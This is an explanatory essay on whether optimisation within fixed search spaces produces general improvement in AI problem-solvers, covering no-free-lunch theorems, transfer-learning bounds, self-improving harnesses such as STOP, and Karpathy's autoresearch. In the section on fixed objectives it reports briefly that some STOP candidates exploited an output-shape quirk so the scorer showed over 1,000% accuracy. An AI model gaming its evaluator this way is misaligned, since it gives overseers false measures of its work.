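# Does optimising within a fixed search space make AI systems better at solving problems in general?

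## What separates a better solution from a better problem-solver?

In computing, optimisation means searching a set of candidates for the one that scores best on some measure. Much of artificial intelligence (AI) works this way. A program tries moves in a game, layouts for a chip or settings for another program, and keeps whatever scores highest. Such a search ends with one good answer to one problem. Making a system better at finding answers is more ambitious, because the system then solves later problems with less effort or better results. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently capable machine could design more capable machines, which could design better ones again. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the later term for this process, recursive self-improvement, to his argument. Ordinary optimisation and self-improvement are easy to confuse because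 engineers use many of the same techniques for both, and a rising score looks the same in either case.

### Tuning one small network

A small neural network that reads handwritten digits is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. Before training starts, someone has to choose the hyperparameters, a handful of settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of each step (the learning rate), the number of layers, and the number of examples processed at a time (the batch size). A bad choice can ruin an otherwise sound network, so practitioners write a second program, a tuner, which trains the network under many different settings and compares the results.

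Suppose the tuner can pick from five learning rates, four depths and three batch sizes. Those 60 combinations are its *search space*, the candidate solutions it can try. Its *objective* is the score it uses to compare them, here the trained network's accuracy on 1,000 digits it was not trained on. The *solution* is the combination the tuner returns, and the tuner itself is the *solver*. The *improver* is whoever or whatever changes the tuner, and in many laboratories this is still a person.

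The settings, the tuner and the process that rewrites tuners can each improve. If the tuner finds better settings, accuracy might rise from 94% to 96%, but the tuner itself stays the same. If someone rewrites the tuner so that it stops hopeless training runs after a minute instead of an hour, other networks may benefit too, such as one that recognises road signs. If the process that rewrites tuners improves, it produces better tuners than it did before.

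### Three nested searches

The same distinction is short to write down. Let $f$ be an objective, with higher scores better, and $X$ the search space that comes with it. Finding the best solution to one problem means finding

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x).$$

A solver $s$ takes an objective and returns a solution, $s(f)$. To judge the solver, one needs many problems, drawn from some distribution $D$ that fixes which problems turn up and how often. The solver's value is its average score, and the best solver is the one with the highest value:

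$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim D}\,[\,f(s(f))\,], \qquad s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} V(s).$$

An improver $m$ takes a solver and returns a changed one, $m(s)$. Its value is the average quality of the solvers that it turns out, over some range $Q$ of starting solvers:

$$W(m) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim Q}\,[\,V(m(s))\,], \qquad m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} W(m).$$

The solver carries out the search in the first formula and is the object of the search in the second. The comparison must also hold the budget equal, because a tuner that wins by training ten times as many networks has not become better at tuning. The choice of $D$ matters a great deal because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no solver would do better on average than any other if every conceivable problem counted equally.

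Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*, carried out the search for a better solver on real networks. Instead of tuning each network separately, they tuned the search strategy on a collection of 1,162 tasks, most of them small neural networks. The strategy was about as simple as a strategy can be: an ordered list of $k$ settings, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_k$, to try one after another. With $f(\tau, \theta_i)$ now standing for the error left after training task $\tau$ under setting $\theta_i$, so that lower is better, they looked for the list that minimises

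$$J(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k) = \sum_{\tau} \min_{i} f(\tau, \theta_i).$$

The inner minimum is the usual search for good settings on one task, and summing over tasks gives a score for the whole list. A list that starts with three near-identical settings scores badly because the second and third don't help on tasks where the first failed. Metz and colleagues built the list greedily, starting with the setting that did best on average and then adding whichever one most reduced the total. The work took about 29 million training runs, but anyone can now reuse the list on a new network just by trying its entries.

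### Language models as solvers

Much of the recent work replaces the tuner with a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. By making these predictions repeatedly, it can write an essay, a proof or a program. Given a problem in words, it produces a candidate solution, so it is a solver, or the main part of one. The rest is the *harness*, the code around the model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, reserve the word "agent" for a model that works in a loop, acting and observing the results until it reaches a stopping condition. They also point out that people can inspect and edit a harness, and so can the agent running inside it.

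An engineer can therefore change such a solver in two places, the harness or the model's weights. One popular way to change the weights is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Drawing a hundred answers from the model and keeping the best one may produce a better solution, but it changes neither the weights nor the harness.

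Because a harness is code, a language model can also rewrite it. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short harness that prompts a model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, for several improved versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best. They then gave the harness its own code to improve. In their notation,

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L),$$

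where $L$ is the language model, $I_t$ is the harness after $t$ rounds, and $\hat{u}$ is the average score that a harness achieves on a set of training tasks. The one program is a solver when it works on a task and an improver when it works on itself. (Zelikman and colleagues call it an improver in both roles.) GPT-4 proposed several well-known search methods for the new harness, among them genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates from the better old ones. The model's weights never changed, and for that reason Zelikman and colleagues do not claim full recursive self-improvement.

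### Four things that can be fixed

The phrase "fixed search space" conflates several restrictions. In the digit example, the *space* is fixed if the tuner can only choose among its 60 combinations. The *objective* is fixed if accuracy on digits remains the score. The *solver* is fixed if the tuner's code stays the same from one run to the next. The *improver* is fixed if the same person or program, working in the same way, makes all the changes to the tuner.

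A search can have an unlimited space and still have a fixed objective. If the tuner could return any program that trains a digit reader, its space would be infinite, but a program that would also be excellent at road signs would get no extra credit. In STOP, candidates could be any string of text, but one unchanging score decided which harness survived. A larger space also contains more ways to score well without doing the task. In an early version of STOP, some candidates returned their predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the scoring code calculated their accuracy as over 1,000%.

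Searching a fixed space can also produce something widely useful. Metz and colleagues chose every entry on their list from a finite set of configurations they had prepared in advance, yet the list sped up tuning on tasks that had not been used to build it. It did so because the objective summed over hundreds of tasks. Whether a search space is fixed or open therefore does not by itself determine whether the search leads to general improvement.

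Chen and colleagues mainly classify self-improvement by whether the objective is fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, whereas open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, with no fixed reference outside the system. They classify nearly all of the literature as bounded. STOP does not fit neatly into this scheme because it rewrites its own improvement machinery while its criterion stays fixed, which is a reason to distinguish changes to the objective from changes to the improver.

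### Transfer and compounding

A gain *transfers* if it shows up on problems that played no part in producing or selecting the change. A gain *compounds* if it makes later gains larger or reduces the time or resources needed to obtain them. Either can occur without the other, though people often treat them as one property called generality.

Two hypothetical tuners both start out producing networks that average 80% accuracy. Each goes through three rounds of improvement, with 100 hours of computing per round. A fixed editing program rewrites tuner A, using a varied set of datasets. Tuner B rewrites itself and practises only on the digit network. In its first round, B discovers that accuracy after a minute of training predicts that network's final accuracy. The one-minute score doesn't predict final accuracy on other datasets, but it lets B test many more changes to itself in the next 100 hours,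 and B finds further shortcuts of the same sort.

| After round | Tuner A, 50 unseen datasets | Tuner B, digits | Tuner B, 50 unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| 2 | 84% | 86% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 94% | 80% |

Tuner A improves by a constant two points each round because nothing it learns is passed to the program that edits it, but its gains transfer to other problems. Tuner B's gains double each round but do not transfer.

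The shape of the curve is weak evidence, though. Improvements usually become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so an improver that adds a steady two points a round may still be getting better. A rising curve could come from a lucky find or from extra computing. To establish compounding, researchers have to give the old and new improvers each the same starting solver and the same budget, then compare what they produce.

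*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* traces one sense of recursive self-improvement to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this sense, improvements must compound, so a change has to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses much the same criterion and adds that changing one component does not necessarily raise a system's general research ability.

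### Three tests of rising strength

The weakest useful test uses new instances of the same task, and passing it rules out memorised answers but little else. Zelikman and colleagues scored their harnesses on a puzzle called learning parity with noise, in which a program must infer a hidden rule from strings of bits, some of them wrongly labelled. They used 20 instances for selection and 50 fresh ones for testing. Over one to three rounds of self-improvement, the average score on the fresh instances rose with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

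New task families are a harder test. Zelikman and colleagues took one of their better harnesses after four rounds and ran it unchanged on five other tasks. It beat the original harness on all five, but by very uneven margins. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. The gains did transfer, though the new tasks were not very different from the original. All five are algorithmic puzzles with a quick automatic score, and one is the original puzzle without the noise.

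Metz and colleagues left whole families of tasks out when they built their list. With no recurrent networks (a type that processes sequences) among the training tasks, searching the list still took roughly a tenth as many trials as random search on recurrent networks. But performance declined gradually as the test networks' sizes moved further from those used in training, so a task can be more or less new. Test sets can also be less new than they look. *ZeroShotOpt* (2025) notes that OptFormer, a tuner that learned from a database of past tuning runs, outdid standard methods on test cases from distributions similar to its training data. That result is closer to success on new instances than to success on new families.

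The most demanding test is whether one system improves solvers more than another does, given the same starting point and budget. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the ignition test for its self-rewriting agent, AIDE². Tuner B would pass if the solvers it produced were scored only on digits, so the full test also scores them on unfamiliar problem families.

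Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver which does better on tasks need not be better at optimising itself. For example, GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed replacing random bits of text in a program, with a low probability for each line. Short task solutions usually survived this, but the longer code of the harness did not. Task performance and self-improvement are most closely related in programming. *Hyperagents* (2026) explains that a better coder is also better equipped to edit itself, because self-modification is a coding task, while a better weather forecaster does not have this advantage.

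### Why a high score does not measure intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the most widely cited account of what a solver has that a solution lacks. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (built-in knowledge), the experience it had to practise on, and how much the tasks differ from that experience. He also separates the system from the "skill program" it produces for a given task, which is nearly the distinction between solver and solution.

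On this view, a high score on one task describes the skill program. According to ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of reasoning benchmarks that began with Chollet's paper, developers with unlimited priors or unlimited training data can reach almost any level of skill and hide how little the system generalises. For example, a tuner that contains a table of the best settings for the digit network would score perfectly on digits but could not tune anything else. Similarly, two tuners might both reach 96%, one after ten trials and the other after ten thousand plus a set of hand-written rules about digits. Their skill would be equal, but the first would score much higher on Chollet's measure.

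Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The definition also does not cover compounding, since a system could acquire new skills very quickly and still be unable to build a system that acquires them faster.

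## Can any method be good at every problem?

A solver that outperforms others on one distribution of problems may do worse than them on another. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that, under certain conditions, no solver outperforms the others over all problems taken together. Much of the confusion about their theorem comes from people leaving out those conditions.

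### The theorem and its conditions

Take a finite set $X$ of candidates and a finite set $Y$ of possible scores. A problem is a function $f$ that gives every candidate a score, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible problems. A search method tries one candidate, observes its score, and uses everything observed so far to choose the next. After $m$ tries it has a list of scores, $d_m$. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any list $d_m$,

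$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2).$$

If all problems count equally, every method has the same chance of producing any given list of scores. Any measure of performance that depends only on the list, such as the best score so far, then has the same average for every method. Hill climbing, which moves to the highest-scoring neighbouring candidate, therefore finds high scores no faster on average than either hill descending, which moves to the lowest-scoring neighbour, or choosing candidates at random.

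Requiring $X$ and $Y$ to be finite excludes little, since a digital computer stores every number in a limited number of bits. The other conditions exclude more. Wolpert and Macready count only the new candidates a method tries, not repeat tries or computing time. The search must also be *black-box*, meaning it gets information about the problem only by trying candidates. The theorem therefore doesn't cover branch and bound, a standard technique that rules out whole groups of candidates by examining partial solutions. Finally, the theorem gives every function in the full set equal weight.

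The proof depends on that last condition. If $f$ is chosen at random from all possible functions, the scores of different candidates are independent, like rolls of separate dice. Whatever scores a method has observed, and whichever untried candidate it picks next, that candidate is equally likely to have any of the $|Y|$ values. Every list of $m$ scores therefore has probability $|Y|^{-m}$ under every method.

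### An example with three candidates

Suppose there are three candidates, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each scoring 0 or 1, and a search succeeds if it finds a 1 within two tries. A plain search tries $a$ and then $b$. A jumping search also starts with $a$, but goes to $c$ if $a$ scores 0. There are eight possible functions assigning scores to the three candidates.

| Scores of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Plain search | Jumping search | Never decreases from $a$ to $c$ |
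|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | succeeds | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | succeeds | fails | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | yes |

Each search succeeds on six functions. They differ on only two, and each wins one of those.

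Now suppose the scores never decrease from $a$ to $c$, as might happen if the candidates were a small, a medium and a large network. That leaves four functions. The plain search succeeds on two of them and the jumping search on three. On the other four functions, the plain search succeeds every time and the jumping search three times, so the two searches tie over all eight. Jumping to $c$ is therefore better if high scores tend to be at that end, but not in general.

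Wolpert and Macready express this geometrically. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$, a method's chance of producing a given list is

$$P(d_m \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a)\, P(f).$$

One can picture the method and the distribution of problems as two arrows with one coordinate per function, and the sum measures how closely they align. On this account, a solver has general ability to the extent that it fits the structure of the problems it actually meets. To solve a wider range of problems, it has to rely on structure that the whole range shares.

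Searches can still do well on average under the theorem. Both searches in the example succeed three times out of four. In a large space where all functions are equally likely, good candidates are scattered throughout, and 300 random tries have about a 95% chance of hitting one in the top 1%.

### Problems that survive shuffling

Later work showed that methods can also tie on smaller sets of functions. If the functions in a set are equally likely, the tie holds exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that redistributing any function's scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set. The three functions with a single 1 form such a set, and any search that tries two different candidates succeeds on two of them. The four functions that never decrease don't form one, because shuffling 0, 0, 1 can give 1, 0, 0, which decreases.

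Closed sets are rare. On three candidates with two scores, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed, and with ten candidates, fewer than one in $10^{300}$ are. We can't conclude much from this count alone, because nobody picks real problems by choosing a set of functions at random.

A better argument is that real problems have regularities. In the previous section's digit tuner, two nearly equal learning rates will usually give nearly equal accuracy. If tuning problems formed a closed set, a problem with the same accuracies scattered at random over the settings would have to be just as common. The list of settings that Metz and colleagues built is direct evidence against this. It beat random search on an unfamiliar type of network, which no list could do if shuffled problems were as common as unshuffled ones.

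A set of problems can fall short of being closed under permutation by a little or a lot. If it is almost closed, the best method will be only slightly better than the rest.

### Are real problems simple?

A similar theorem holds for learning from labelled examples. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version in which a learner receives the correct labels for some items and guesses the rest. If every possible labelling is equally likely, all learners guess wrong equally often on average, which is half the time when there are two labels. Lattimore and Hutter find this assumption absurd because it implies that, after 1,000 years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one.

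Lattimore and Hutter propose giving simple problems more weight. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million 1s, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the results themselves. The Solomonoff prior is a probability distribution that favours strings with short programs. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if labellings follow this prior, some learner does better than chance. They call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't establish how much better. No program can compute the prior exactly. Their proof also covers only classification, and they remark that optimisation is more complex because a search's own choices affect what it observes.

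Even a learner with the right preference can fail if its examples are too narrow. In one of their illustrations, the items are the 16 strings of four bits, and each string's label is its first bit. Suppose a learner always adopts the simplest rule that fits its examples, and receives only the eight strings starting with 0. All its examples have the label 0, so it will probably adopt the rule that every label is 0 and get the other eight strings wrong. If coin tosses decide which strings it receives, it will very likely find the correct rule.

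In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested in several ways whether real data favour simplicity. A random string of bits has at most about one chance in 500,000 of being the output of a program 20 bits shorter than itself. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most of the labels shrank well below their raw size.

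They also turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into an image with one pixel per column. They trained small convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, on these images. Tables have no spatial layout for such a network to use, yet the networks predicted well, and a preference for simple functions was enough to explain most of their accuracy. Language models showed a similar preference. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a number sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, and even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

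This is good evidence that a single preference suits many kinds of data. It is weaker evidence about problems in general, because people chose and collected these datasets, presumably expecting to find a pattern. The experiments also concern learning from examples, not search. Results like that of Metz and colleagues are more relevant to search.

### Someone still has to know the structure

Even if the world is full of structure, a solver benefits only if its search method fits that structure. Someone who didn't know that the scores never decrease would have had no reason to prefer the jumping search.

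Running several methods for a while and continuing with the best doesn't avoid this difficulty, because that procedure is itself a search method and the theorem covers it too. Wolpert and Macready point out that, without further assumptions, a method's record so far on a problem can't be used to predict how it will do on the rest of that problem. The same applies to an improver. If each new problem came at random from the set of all functions, a tuner's success on earlier problems wouldn't help predict its success on the next one, and rewriting the tuner would gain nothing.

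Goldblum and colleagues reply that real data do share structure, and that choosing a suitable method can then require relatively little data. Suppose someone picks the best of 100 million models by their accuracy on 20,000 examples kept out of training. They calculate that, with 99% probability, the winner's accuracy on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on those 20,000. So even when the fixed set of models is huge, the winner's score needn't be a fluke. But the calculation covers only new examples of the same task, so it doesn't show that the winner, or the way of finding it, would be any good on another task.

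### Learning a bias from many tasks

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, Baxter (2011) asks when a system can learn the right assumptions from other tasks. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour some rules over others that fit its examples equally well. In Baxter's model, the bias is the learner's hypothesis space $H$, the set of rules it can return. If the space is too large, the learner needs a great many examples to narrow it down, and if it is too small, it may not contain a good rule.

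Usually an engineer chooses $H$. Baxter's learner chooses it from a family $\mathbb{H}$ of possible spaces. It receives $n$ tasks, drawn from a distribution $D$, with $m$ labelled examples of each. The aim is to find a space with a low value of

$$\mathrm{er}_D(H) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim D}\left[\,\inf_{h \in H} \mathrm{er}_P(h)\,\right],$$

where $\mathrm{er}_P(h)$ is the error of rule $h$ on task $P$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expression in brackets is the lowest error that any rule in $H$ can achieve on that task, so a good space contains a good rule for most tasks that are likely to turn up. Metz and colleagues scored their list of settings in the same way, with the list in the place of $H$.

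The learner can't calculate this quantity, because it has only a sample of tasks. It can calculate $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(H)$, the average of the lowest errors on the examples it has. Baxter proves that the two are close if

$$n \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8\,C_1}{\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{n\,\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8\,C_2}{\delta},\; \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

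With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $H$ in the family then satisfies

$$\mathrm{er}_D(H) \le \widehat{\mathrm{er}}(H) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error and $\delta$ is the risk that the sample is misleading. $C_1$ is roughly the number of spaces in the family that differ noticeably in the tasks they suit. $C_2$ is roughly the number of noticeably different ways to solve all $n$ tasks using rules from one shared space.

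A minimum number of tasks is also required, and adding examples can't make up for having too few tasks. The second condition has $n$ in its denominator, so the examples needed to learn the bias can be spread across the tasks. Baxter applies this to a neural network whose first layers, with $W$ weights, compute $k$ features for every task, while each task has its own small output layer. Ignoring constants and the accuracy terms, each task needs about $k + W/n$ examples. With 100,000 weights and 20 features, a single task would need about 100,020 examples, but 1,000 tasks would need only about 120 each. Once the network has learned good features, a new task needs about 20.

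However, the guarantee for new tasks requires on the order of $W$ training tasks. With a margin of 0.1 and a 5% risk, the general formula requires about 130,000 tasks even for the smallest possible family. Far fewer tasks have been enough in practice. Baxter reports an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 new ones, although the features had several hundred thousand parameters. His conditions are sufficient for transfer, but he could not show that so many tasks are necessary.

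The guarantee also applies only to the average error over the distribution that the training tasks came from. If that average is 2%, as many as a tenth of the tasks could have errors of 20% or more. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks from a different distribution.

Prior assumptions are still needed, because someone must choose the family $\mathbb{H}$, a choice Baxter calls the "hyper-bias". He argues that this is often much easier than choosing the bias itself, because it only requires assuming that some useful set of features exists, not specifying the features. The family doesn't change, so his learner, like the search by Metz and colleagues, gets transferable results from a fixed search space.

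### Why the tasks must differ

A thousand tasks may be near-copies of one another, so the number of tasks alone is a poor guide to how well a bias will transfer. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, include the variety of the tasks in the bound itself. They assume that every task has two parts: a shared representation, which turns the raw input into a few useful numbers, and a task-specific function of those numbers. The learner fits the representation on $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each. It then keeps the representation fixed and uses $m'$ examples of a new task to fit the task-specific part. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is at most

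$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{shared}} + n\,c_{\text{task}}}{n\,m}} + \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{m'}}.$$

The complexities of the two parts are $c_{\text{shared}}$ and $c_{\text{task}}$. The first term is the error from an imperfect representation, and it shrinks as the total number of training examples, $nm$, grows, provided that each task also has many examples. The second is the error from learning what is specific to the new task. It includes $c_{\text{task}}$ but not $c_{\text{shared}}$, which is why transfer saves examples.

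Tripuraneni and colleagues define the diversity of the training tasks, $\nu$, by comparing the average extra error that a wrong representation causes on those tasks with the most it could cause on a new one. The extra error on a new task is at most $1/\nu$ times the average in training, plus a small allowance. If $\nu$ is large, a representation that would fail on new tasks also does badly in training, so the learner can reject it, but a representation can look perfect in training and still be useless on new tasks if $\nu$ is close to zero.

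Suppose the input is 100 measurements of a house, and everything worth predicting depends on just two numbers, its size and its state of repair. If all the training tasks depend only on size, the examples contain no information about how to calculate the state of repair. Adding more examples or more tasks of the same kind doesn't help. On a new task that depends on the state of repair, the system will fail or have to learn from scratch.

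When each task is a weighted sum of $r$ such numbers, the exact condition is that the training tasks' weights must together span all $r$ dimensions. With fewer than $r$ tasks, $\nu$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution and that the correct representation is among those the learner can choose. Both are strong assumptions. Even two image tasks violate the first if one uses pictures of digits and the other uses pictures of road signs.

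### Training on one task

Baxter's condition on $n$ rules out any guarantee for a system trained on a single task, however many examples it has. He also explains that a bias learned this way tends to be useless for other tasks because the ideal hypothesis space for one task contains only the solution to that task. Looking for the best bias is then the same as looking for the answer. The tuner in the previous section that contained a table of the best settings for digits had this sort of bias. In the linear case of Tripuraneni and colleagues, one task covers only one dimension, so $\nu$ is zero whenever $r$ is greater than one.

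Training on one task may still transfer to others, because both results are upper bounds, and an infinite upper bound is compatible with a small error. If all the tasks depend on one number, a single task may be enough to learn it. The designers may also have given the system a suitable bias, as the simplicity of neural networks suggests they often do. But a good score on the training task is no evidence that the bias will suit other tasks, because a narrow representation can score as well on that task as a broadly useful one.

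What counts as one task is also unclear. Engineers normally treat recognising 1,000 faces as one problem with one objective. Baxter treats it as 1,000 tasks, each of distinguishing one face from all others, and the features a network learns from them may then work for new faces. A single fixed objective can therefore contain a lot of variety. Researchers who train learned optimisers on large collections of tasks, or language models on many domains, rely on such variety.

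These results concern only transfer. Baxter's procedure for learning a bias is no better after 1,000 tasks than before the first, so his theory does not describe improvement that compounds.

### Does the theorem rule out general intelligence?

People often cite the no free lunch theorems as proof that a general-purpose algorithm is impossible, and some conclude that general intelligence is impossible too. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that general intelligence would be "essentially futile" in a world without structure, but points out that such a world contradicts our experience.

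The argument fails first because of its definition of "general", which requires a solver to do better than others across all functions, weighted equally. Almost all of those functions are noise. If the candidates are strings of 300 bits, a typical function has no description much shorter than a table with $2^{300}$ entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could write such a problem down, and nobody would want it solved. Chollet's definition of intelligence refers to a range of tasks, not all conceivable ones.

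The theorem does not depend on whether the solver is a machine, so if it ruled out general ability in software, it would also rule it out in people. Yet the same person can learn to cook, drive and do calculus, because these activities share structure that human brains can exploit. The theorem gives no reason why a machine could not exploit that structure too.

Many real problems also fall outside the theorem's conditions. A language model that receives a problem in words, or can read the code that will score its answer, has information that a black-box search lacks. Wolpert and Macready later proved that their theorem does not hold for self-play, in which candidate players improve by competing with one another. Some self-play methods are better than others even on average over all such problems.

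The no free lunch theorems do support a weaker claim, which is that no black-box solver is better than the rest without assumptions about its problems, and that assumptions that help with some problems will hurt with others. Goldblum and colleagues go further and say that the theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models. That is too strong, since the theorems show why a solver's success on one set of problems is no evidence about another set unless the two have something in common. But Goldblum and colleagues are right that the theorems are not an argument against automating machine learning or science. Experiments are needed to find out how much structure the relevant problems share and how much of it a given system has captured.

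## What remains after an AI system has optimised one problem?

Besides an answer, a search on one problem may produce a record of what failed, a better search method, or code that speeds up other work. It normally doesn't change the language model that did the searching, so whether it adds to anyone's general ability to solve problems depends on which of these products are useful on other problems.

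### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a program called autoresearch in March 2026. It has a language-model agent improve the training of a much smaller language model. The agent may edit only one file, the script that defines and trains the small model, and each training run lasts five minutes. The score is the small model's *validation bits per byte*, roughly the number of bits it needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

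The loop has three steps:

1. The agent reads the script and the earlier results, then makes an edit.
2. The script trains the small model for five minutes and measures its score.
3. If the score has improved, the edit stays and the next round builds on it. Otherwise the agent goes back to the previous version.

The search space is very large, because the agent may change almost anything in the script, including the network's architecture. The objective and the solver are fixed. A person writes the agent's instructions in a separate text file, so that person is the improver. The time limit also affects what the agent can find, since an edit that helps only after an hour of training looks like a failure after five minutes.

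*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or about 3%. Karpathy had already spent months tuning the same set-up by hand. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent found small adjustments he had overlooked, some of which interact in ways that people easily miss.

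Karpathy reports results for a larger model in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the list of records for his open-source project for training small language models. The leaderboard tracks how long a machine with eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs) takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. The agent had worked on a model of depth 12, and its changes cut the time for a model of depth 24 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. Over five runs, the new version's average test score was 0.2690, above GPT-2's 0.2565, so the faster training did not come from stopping with a worse model.

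The changes therefore transferred to a larger model of the same design. Even this modest kind of transfer isn't automatic within nanochat. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that a batch size of about half a million tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) suited the model of depth 12 but was too small for one of depth 26, where a million worked better. He then replaced the number with a formula that calculates the batch size from the depth. The formula is more reusable than either number because it accounts for how the best batch size changes with the size of the model.

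Other people can also reuse the loop. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. He had no use for Karpathy's 20 edits, but the program that found them also worked on his problem. The solver already had this ability before it worked on nanochat.

Kahn also points out that the agent was adjusting a different, less sophisticated model, not itself. The agent's own weights did not change during the experiments, so on an unrelated project it would have had to start again unless someone gave it notes. Karpathy made the next improvement to the search by telling the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, another project for training small models quickly. As he explained on Hacker News (2026), the agent then wrote new architecture code as well as adjusting settings, and the time fell from 1.80 to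 1.65 hours.

### Older tuning methods against language models

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered automated machine learning, which has used such loops for years. He replied that earlier methods of searching for network designs were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this dispute on Karpathy's own training script.

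Ferreira and colleagues extracted 14 settings from the script and gave each one a range, which created a fixed search space. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of GPU time and repeated every run three times. CMA-ES, one of the classical methods, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that scored well. TPE, another classical method, builds one statistical model of the good settings and another of the bad ones, and tries settings that are much more probable under the model of the good ones. One language-model agent chose values for the same 14 settings, and another could edit the whole script, as in autoresearch.

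| Method | What it could change | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting script | nothing | about 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | whole script | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | whole script | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
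| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

In the fixed space, the agent stayed close to the starting values and did worse than random search. Two other methods built around a language model explored too widely and ran out of GPU memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, although they could see every earlier failure. Random search, which learns nothing, ran out of memory in 56%. CMA-ES and TPE did so in 16% and 11%, because they keep a running summary of which regions work.

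Editing the code freely narrowed the gap, but Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the gap remained even with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time. That conclusion seems too strong for TPE, which won by 0.0002 when scores typically varied by about ten times as much between repeated runs. It would be fairer to call this a tie on one task with models from early 2026.

The hybrid, Centaur, did best. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial, but in 30% of trials a language model is given the proposal and CMA-ES's internal state, and can replace the proposal. In one case, the language model changed a proposed batch size of 133,143 to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware, and chose a more memory-efficient form of attention. CMA-ES has no such knowledge built in. But when the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was given 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, much worse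 than CMA-ES alone.

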